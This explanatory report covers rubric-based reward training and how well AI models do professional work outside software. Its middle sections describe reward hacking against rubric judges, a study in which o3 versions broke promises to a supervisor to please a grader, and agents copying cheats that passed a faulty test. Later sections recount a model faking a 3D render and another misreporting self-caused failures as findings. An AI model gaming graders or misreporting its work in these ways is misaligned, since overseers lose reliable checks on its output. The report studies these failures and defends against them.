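A rubric is a list of criteria against which a person or a model grades an output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. They work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. For each question, an expert or a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer.
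2. The writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
5. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. GRPO then uses this reward instead of a simple pass or failure.

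An invented rubric for one supplier contract could look like this, with two reviews to grade:

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the contract has no cap on liability (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Gives the number of the automatic renewal clause (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests better wording (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Cites no clause that doesn't exist (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
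| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Partial credit helps with hard tasks because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this at the investment firm Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups when the reward was pass-or-fail, and within 44% when it combined a rubric with a graded automatic score.

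Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 health conversations that they had kept out of training:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall grade | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
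| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric versions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade, which worked better than adding up weights. In the main experiments, rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions of GPQA, relative to a judge that gave an overall grade without a rubric. The HealthBench gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The smaller GPQA gain is better evidence that the model improved, because GPQA is multiple choice.

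The rubrics people wrote were no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. So if a model can draft criteria from old contracts with the lawyers' notes, a firm's lawyers might not have to write thousands of them. They should still check the drafts, since *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, cites a measured gap of 27% between model-written and expert-written rubrics. A single generic rubric for every contract probably won't work. When Gunjal and colleagues used one list of criteria for all questions, it missed what mattered in each.

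### How good the judge has to be

A rubric makes grading easier for a judge model, especially a small one. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) found that small judges with a rubric for each task gave a better training signal than leading models with generic scoring. The judge has to grade every attempt, so its size affects the cost of training.

But a cheap judge makes more mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, compared judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were passing criteria that the majority had rejected.

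A firm can test a judge before relying on it. At Vanguard, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria and checked the judge's scores against expert labels before training the model. Two measures of search quality were up to 6% and 6.7% higher than with pass-or-fail rewards. The result shows that the method needs little expert time, but the training and test questions came from a public set of general questions, so whether it works on financial documents remains untested.

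### Splitting a job into parts

The Vanguard project also split its grading between a program and a judge. The program could check whether the search had found a passage with the answer, so the judge only had to grade the rewritten question. The reward was a weighted average of the two scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a similar result, in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

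Contract review could be split as follows:

| Part of the job | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Find the renewal date and the liability cap | Compare with labels from old contracts |
| Compare the terms with what the firm accepts | Apply a rule, once lawyers have written down the acceptable terms |
| Notice a missing protection | Delete a clause from a complete contract and see whether the model reports it |
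| Explain the risk to a manager | Use a rubric and a judge |
| Decide whether to sign | None |

The third check is attractive because the program can record which clause it deleted. But if the deletion leaves a gap in the numbering, the model may learn to look for gaps, which won't help with a contract that never had the clause. Even with good checks for the first four parts, someone still has to make the decision in the last one.

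### Simulated workplaces

To learn work that changes things, such as issuing refunds, a model needs a place to practice. It can practice in a simulated workplace, which is a copy of a company's databases and tools. After each attempt, a program can check the end state, such as whether the right customer received the right refund, and then reset the copy.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the support desk of an invented seller of computer parts. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets. As in a real company, the records include conflicting times and missing entries. For each task, the model makes 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the company. A judge grades each final reply against an expert's rubric, with criteria as specific as whether the reply mentions that a power supply is too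 weak for a graphics card.

After one training pass through 1,000 tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of the held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5% to 7.4% on three outside benchmarks. One of these, Tool Decathlon, checks results by running them, so the model had learned more than how to get high scores from the judge. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the environment as part of its product line. They trained only one model, so they can't say which features of the workplace produced the gain.

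A language model can also simulate office software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained a small model in such a simulation and tested it on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. The model scored 64.7 on tasks with two applications, compared with 60.8 for a model trained in the benchmark's real environment. The simulated environment gave more useful error messages than the real one, such as a warning that a meeting overlapped with lunch. This is early evidence for Patel's expectation that cheap imitations of common programs will speed up progress in computer use.

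### Generating the tasks themselves

Practice also requires many tasks. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 112,686 of them across 612 occupations. In one, the agent has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons.

1. A language model invents a plausible request, starting from a list of occupations, a documented skill or a real work document. Here, it asks for a three-year cost comparison of four suppliers.
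2. It works backward from the finished comparison to the facts that the agent will need, and decides which file should contain each fact.
3. An agent collects real files and invents the rest, such as the suppliers' price quotations.
4. Another agent tries to do the task and reports anything that makes it impossible. In this case, one quotation doesn't say whether freight is included.
5. A further agent adds the freight charge without revealing the answer, and the trial starts again. Tasks that still don't work after three repairs are dropped.
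6. A strong model, GLM-5.3, does the task, and a smaller model learns from its work by supervised fine-tuning.

The repairs made a clear difference. In a sample of 5,000 tasks, they reduced the share with contradictions between files from 26% to 5%.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, raising its rating on GDPval-AA from 879 to 1565. GDPval-AA ranks models by having a model judge compare pairs of submissions on professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval. The 686-point gain means the trained model should win about 98% of comparisons with its earlier self. The 879 is an official rating, but the researchers estimated the 1565 themselves. Their estimates for three other models differed from the official ratings by 19 points on average, so the 1565 is unlikely to be far wrong. The model also improved on three other benchmarks of professional work.

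The first 5,000 tasks produced 447 of the 686 points, and going from 75,000 to 110,000 tasks added only 13. The model may have learned mostly general habits, such as how to use its tools and finish a long job, and much less about the 612 occupations. The choice of teacher mattered more than the last 35,000 tasks, since training with a weaker teacher on the same 30,000 tasks gave a rating 235 points lower.

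WorkFactory generated tasks but no checks for them. Its filters removed teacher outputs that were missing, repetitive or very thin, without judging whether the rest were correct. A judge compared the teacher's work with another model's only for the longest 5%. Zeng and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, left out tasks that depend on images, and had no professionals grade the results. All three models they trained scored below their teacher on all four benchmarks, as expected from imitation. The project shows that generated tasks can pass on a strong model's office skills cheaply, but not yet that they can take a model beyond its teacher.

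*WorkGenesis* (2026) comes closer, because each of its 20,000 generated tasks has a rubric. Training on demonstrations raised its model's success rate on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, from 13.4% to 25.2%. But it also leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

### The trade in expert tasks

A growing industry supplies AI companies with tasks and checks written by professionals. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Foody's company Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $130 per contractor per day, although this is gig work and the hours probably vary a lot.

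A finished task is more than a question. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 tasks from Snorkel AI, each of which comes with:

- a request, like one from a manager or client
- source files, typically six
- a grading rubric
- one solution by an expert alone and one by an expert with AI
- a record of the time involved. An expert working alone would need about four hours for the typical task.

The professionals who write such tasks are often expensive to hire. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers built the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which are set in 33 simulated work settings.

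Experts spent about 1,200 hours making the 120 financial tasks in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), or ten hours per task. That includes the source files, reference answers and rubrics. The tasks are in 20 groups of six, with one rubric per group. One expert drafted each rubric, and a second tried it on all six tasks and looked for gaps. At ten hours per task, making as many tasks as WorkFactory would take 1.1 million hours, or more than a year's work for 500 experts.

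An AI company has little reason to pay for a rubric listing the liability terms that one manufacturer refuses to sign. Firms will probably have to write such company-specific criteria themselves.

### What an imperfect check lets through

The earlier example of a verifier that accepts some incorrect attempts follows a general formula. If a share p of outputs is right, and a check accepts all of these but also a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

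p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 5% of outputs are right, and the check passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones, the share of passed outputs that are right is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 72%. If only 1% of outputs are right, the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34%.

| Outputs that are right | Check passes 0.5% of wrong ones | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 71% |
| 5% | 91% | 72% | 34% |
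| 1% | 67% | 34% | 9% |

An error rate of 2% is optimistic for a model judge. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, even GPT-5 wrongly passed about 4% of all criteria. The rate is higher when counting only the criteria that should have failed.

Training can also change both numbers. Suppose a model starts at 5% right, and the check passes 2% of wrong outputs and so accepts 6.9% of all outputs. If training raises the share of right outputs to 20%, the check accepts 21.6% of outputs, and 93% of those are right. But the model may instead learn to write wrong outputs that look right. If the share of right outputs stays at 5% but 10% of wrong ones now pass, the check accepts 14.5% of outputs, and only 34% of those are right. The acceptance rate more than doubles in both cases, so a firm that watches only this rate can't tell which has happened.

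### Scoring higher and answering worse

The second case is reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes anything that raises the judge's score without making the answer better, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. Some agents in PostTrainBench did something similar with a fixed scoring method by training on test questions.

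*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on similar rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had written and the training hadn't used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in text.

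Much of the damage came from adding up the points for each criterion. In the contract example, reviews A and B got the same reward even though A missed the most important thing. A model in training tends to learn whatever earns points most easily, and reminding someone to drink water is easier than making a correct diagnosis. Length alone wasn't the cause, since making the answers 42% shorter didn't improve the score on the physicians' criteria.

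A better judge doesn't fully solve this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with their stronger judge, then had three leading models compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

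These results come from small models graded by other models, and they don't apply to every kind of work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue. Medicine may be a better guide to contract review, because one missed problem can outweigh everything else in the answer.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to care about the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

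1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

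A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. On other tasks, the trend was weaker or varied. But the comparison is strong evidence about the cause, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. A model that tries to please the grader is hard to recognize because it acts just like one that tries to do the job, as long as the grader rewards what the firm wants. The two act differently when the grader is wrong or absent, and a firm may check only a small sample of the model's work once it is in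 service.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can pick up reward hacking from each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents got programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

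In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no submission was labeled as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

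Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They could see code that passed the faulty test, even if the record also included the reviewer's refusal.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the figures don't measure how common such cheating is in ordinary work. But a firm that lets agents learn from a shared folder of accepted work has a similar arrangement, and if a bad contract review passes the check, agents could copy its faults in many later reviews.

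When an honest agent posted one warning about the faulty test, the number of agents who followed a cheater fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective after the record listed a cheat as accepted. Starting a fresh agent with only the previous agent's notes almost removed the effect on the next problem. A firm should therefore delete bad work from the shared record rather than just mark it as rejected.

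### Hidden tests, more judges and human audits

Developers who think they can manufacture good checks have several replies to this evidence. One is to keep some criteria hidden from training. In the medical experiment, hidden criteria showed damage that the normal score missed. Hidden criteria can also show when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their weaker judge, the model's score on an outside health benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark, while the training reward was still rising. A firm with a hidden test could have kept the version from step 200, but the test wouldn't have helped the model improve past that point.

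Using several judges should reduce errors. If three judges each pass 10% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, a majority will pass only 2.8%. Real judges' mistakes are less independent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as passing an answer that met only half of a criterion. Judges from different companies may help. *RRSI* (2026) used three, showed them each pair of outputs in both orders, and took the majority verdict. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a second, stronger judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

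Better evidence supports replacing a weak judge with a strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the medical criteria that a model had just begun to pass. The share of these that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Developers can also repair the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the contract example, the firm could group the liability cap with the ban on invented clauses. Review A would then get 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34, while B would keep its 0.66. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria and describing what makes each group fail raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

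The evidence for human audits is less direct. In one of Vaid's experiments, a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, and the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. No one had done an audit, so this tests the effect of announcing one. The stronger reason for audits is that they measure what the formula requires. If lawyers grade 100 randomly chosen reviews that the check has accepted, and 72 are right, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a check whose accepted work is 72% right from one whose accepted work is 34% right. The lawyers should grade without seeing the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges changed their preference when they could see one.

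## How well AI does professional work outside software

Lawyers can measure how good one model is at one task by grading 100 of its contract reviews. Several groups have used expert graders in the same way across many occupations, on work ranging from a single well-specified document to a batch of one employer's real tasks. The results show how far AI has come in work that few programs can check. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because labs also buy training tasks in many of the same fields.

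### One document with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic of these tests. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and a few take weeks.

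For a public subset of 220 tasks, the comparison works as follows:

1. The model does the task, starting from the same request and files as the professional.
2. Another expert in the occupation sees both results without labels and ranks them. This takes over an hour.
3. The researchers collect three results from each model and have three experts grade each one, which makes nine comparisons per task.
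4. The model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 later matched the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. The leading models are now several releases newer and presumably further ahead, but GDPval-AA, the variant used for WorkFactory, doesn't measure their lead over people.

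Parity is a weaker result than it may seem. The expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If one of the two results is always better and graders make mistakes independently, each grader would pick the better result about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A model that beat the professional on every task would then score only about 82%. The score also ignores how much better or worse each result is, so a model that did slightly better than the professional on half the tasks and disastrously on the other half would be at parity.

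Some of the early failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to convert its files to images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A program or a careful second look can catch some of a report's flaws, even though judging the whole report may take an expert.

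Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. They also put everything the model needs into the request, and the model did worse when they gave it less context. In contract review, this would mean giving the model the contract, the list of terms the firm accepts and a template for the memo. The model wouldn't have to check whether the list is current. Epoch AI concluded in a February 2026 review that progress on such benchmarks should correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for this progress to indicate full automation.

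### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI's success rate depends on the length of a task, because this affects how much warning workers get. In METR's measurements of software and research tasks, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. As models improve, their success rate on tasks of a given length therefore rises from near zero to near 100% in a short time, like a crashing wave. If success depends little on length, it rises gradually for short and long tasks alike, like a tide.

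The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation.

1. They had GPT-4 screen the catalog and kept tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. They wrote two concrete examples of each task and had five models answer each one, out of more than 40 models in the survey.
3. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means that the answer is minimally sufficient without any edits, an 8 that it is of average quality, and a 9 that it is superior.

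The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. The researchers fitted a curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by 0.31 each time the task becomes ten times longer. For the average success rate of 60%, the log-odds are 0.405. On a task ten times as long they are 0.095, which corresponds to 52%. Their three fitted curves give these rates:

| Length of task | Minimally sufficient | At least average | Superior |
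|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which 60% of answers are sufficient | 60% | 49% | 26% |
| Ten times as long | 52% | 42% | 21% |
| A hundred times as long | 45% | 34% | 18% |

The success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so Mertens and colleagues conclude that automation looks like a rising tide. Requiring superior rather than sufficient work has a larger effect than lengthening the task, lowering the success rate by more than half.

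A possible reason for the difference from METR's results is that success falls faster as tasks get longer when more steps depend on earlier ones. One wrong line can stop a whole program from working, whereas a market report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough. Success clearly fell with length in about a quarter of job families, and the researchers couldn't detect any effect in the rest.

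On tasks of three to four hours, the leading models' success rate rose from about 50% in spring 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months. Each doubling requires an improvement of only about two percentage points, because success rates fall by only that much when tasks are twice as long.

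If the trend continues, models will reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, at the minimally sufficient level. The researchers consider this a fast scenario. Nearly perfect work would take much longer. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so cutting it from 35% to 1% would take a little over five halvings, or 12 to 16 years. Firms could therefore automate product descriptions, where one bad result in ten may be acceptable, long before contract review, where one missed liability clause in a hundred may be too many.

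Average success rates by job family ranged from 47% for legal work to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair, though the second figure counts only the parts of those jobs that involve text. The newest models in the analysis, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now over a year old, so current rates are probably higher.

Success on these tasks rose steadily even though most of them have no automatic check, which is evidence against the idea that progress outside checkable work has stalled. The survey can't show whether AI's performance on uncheckable work is falling further behind its performance on checkable work, because it has no matching set of checkable tasks.

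### Harder tasks and stricter pass marks

Scores are much lower on tests that companies built to be difficult. In GDP.xlsx, a test by Surge AI, models must find evidence in workbooks, such as a company's financial model or a laboratory's results, and give answers a professional could rely on. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 22.9%. The ranking doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

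A spreadsheet calculation is usually easier to check than a judgment about a patient or an investment. If ease of checking determined how well models do, the spreadsheet test should be among the easier ones. The scores of a single model, Opus 5.5, don't follow that order:

| Test by Surge AI | Work | Score of Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann-bench | Research mathematics | 80.0% |
| EnterpriseBench Corecraft | Tasks in a simulated seller of computer parts | 74.4% |
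| HANDBOOK.md | Office tasks under a 100-page company handbook | 52.3% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Clinical, pharmacy, insurance and compliance work | 48.3% |
| sudo L7 | Senior engineering decisions | 45.6% |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Corporate finance, credit and investing | 42.5% |
| GDP.xlsx | Professional spreadsheets | 30.3% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax assignments | 9.2% |

Mathematics is at the top of the table, as verifier's law would predict. But spreadsheets and tax, which both have many right and wrong answers, are at the bottom. The tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as a pass. To pass a tax assignment, for example, an agent has to earn 95% of the points in a long rubric. The table therefore can't show how much the lack of a check hurts performance in either kind of work.

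An example in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) suggests that tax is also hard because an agent has to notice what a client needs to know but hasn't asked, just as a contract reviewer has to notice a missing clause. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether it would be better for her taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax exemption on either date. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or was delayed. Once an agent thinks to mention that date, checking it against the tax rules is easy.

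SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where its makers expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on November 1. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. With about 200 tasks, the three-point gap between them could easily be chance.

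These low scores have causes besides the models' abilities. Safety systems block some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and each blocked task counts as a failure. In law and finance, the normal grading gives no credit for partly correct work. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out the three fields with blocked tasks and gives partial credit in law and finance. A firm choosing a model for contract review would want both legal scores, using the partial-credit score to judge how much the model would help a lawyer and the strict score to judge how often the lawyer could use its work unchanged.

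### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio work and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

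The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the researchers also improved the agents' setup. They gave each agent a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs and added a second agent that critiques the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run.

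One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a jeweler would not have accepted the ring. Another client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model.

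Such fakes are one reason the Center for AI Safety still pays people to judge the work. It tried an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides which a client would accept. The researchers had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch the bathroom fake, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use this kind of judge to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough.

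Success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as coding or digital art, but fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Mertens and colleagues found much the same with text tasks and different graders, so outside software, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

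### Ordinary work at one organization

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried three tasks:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
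- Two agents tried to copy a finished article from Google Docs into a newsletter. One struggled to copy and paste the text. The other managed the text but invented the footnotes.

The last task takes Ho about two hours and requires almost no judgment. It is also the easiest of the three to check, since a program could compare the footnotes with the originals. Yet the agents arguably did worse at it than at writing the article. This fits Patel's view that a check helps little when practice takes a lot of resources, as it would here because the task involves clicking through other companies' websites.

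In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this "still a failed task". Every task would have needed revision or a new attempt. The best models did well at coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to learn a style from examples or use judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many of Epoch AI's graphics as examples but produced a chart crammed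 with information, while a staff designer made a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could have counted the empty answers, but someone had to suspect that the experiment caused them.

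A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. Suppose a piece of work has ten criteria, and the model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real criteria aren't independent, so the chances of a perfect result are probably better than the table shows, at least in the upper rows. But the table does show how steady progress on individual criteria can become a sudden change for whole tasks, and the people whose job is to produce finished work could feel that change as sudden too. When a model goes from 90% to 99% on each criterion, the share of work that needs no correction rises from about a third to nine-tenths.

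Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The firm's staff now partly automate this step, which has the clearest specification of any part of the work. They kept the rest because Fable 5.1 failed when it had to design a graphic in the house style.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The test is small, and the employer wrote the criteria, but the employer would also have to use the work.

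### A whole workday

ORGWorld puts an agent through a simulated nine-hour day at a company, with nine office systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent must answer routine requests while moving projects forward with several departments, and new tasks can arrive during the day (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). It passes only if it finishes everything it was responsible for and does nothing the rules prohibit. Software checks both conditions.

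Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the 56 workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. With so few workdays, Fable 5.2's score has a standard error of about six percentage points.

This is a remarkable result for a test in which one forbidden action spoils a whole day. It also shows that agents may be able to do long, busy work with many rules. But the software can only check what its designers thought of, such as whether the agent sent a form to the right department. It can't easily check whether the agent's email annoyed a colleague, and simulated colleagues don't remember the email next month.

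Nobody has a comparable score for running a business. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of a person's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues, and estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The experiment is good evidence that AI can plan a business, but it doesn't show that AI can run one, because Mollick stopped it before any customer could pay.

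### Comparing like with like

These scores aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty, context, length and scoring as well as in how easily anyone can check the work. Otherwise they would imply that a full day of office work (69.6%) is easier than a spreadsheet (38.3%). Work that is easy to check can also be hard to do. The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific workflows, was 30% at its first release. A low score on a professional task therefore doesn't by itself show that a missing check is the problem.

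Some comparisons hold more of these factors constant than others:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long tasks in the Remote Labor Index, or in the MIT survey | Graders and type of test | Length, which explains little |
| GDPval tasks with full and reduced context | Tasks | Context, which matters |
| One model on all of Surge AI's tests | Model | Little, because difficulty and pass marks vary |
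| Fable 5.2 on ORGWorld and on Epoch AI's tasks | Model, and the need for a lot of context | Length and context from the rest, but difficulty still varies |
| Well-defined and open-ended parts of one project | Model, context, length and usually the graders | Most of the factors, except difficulty |

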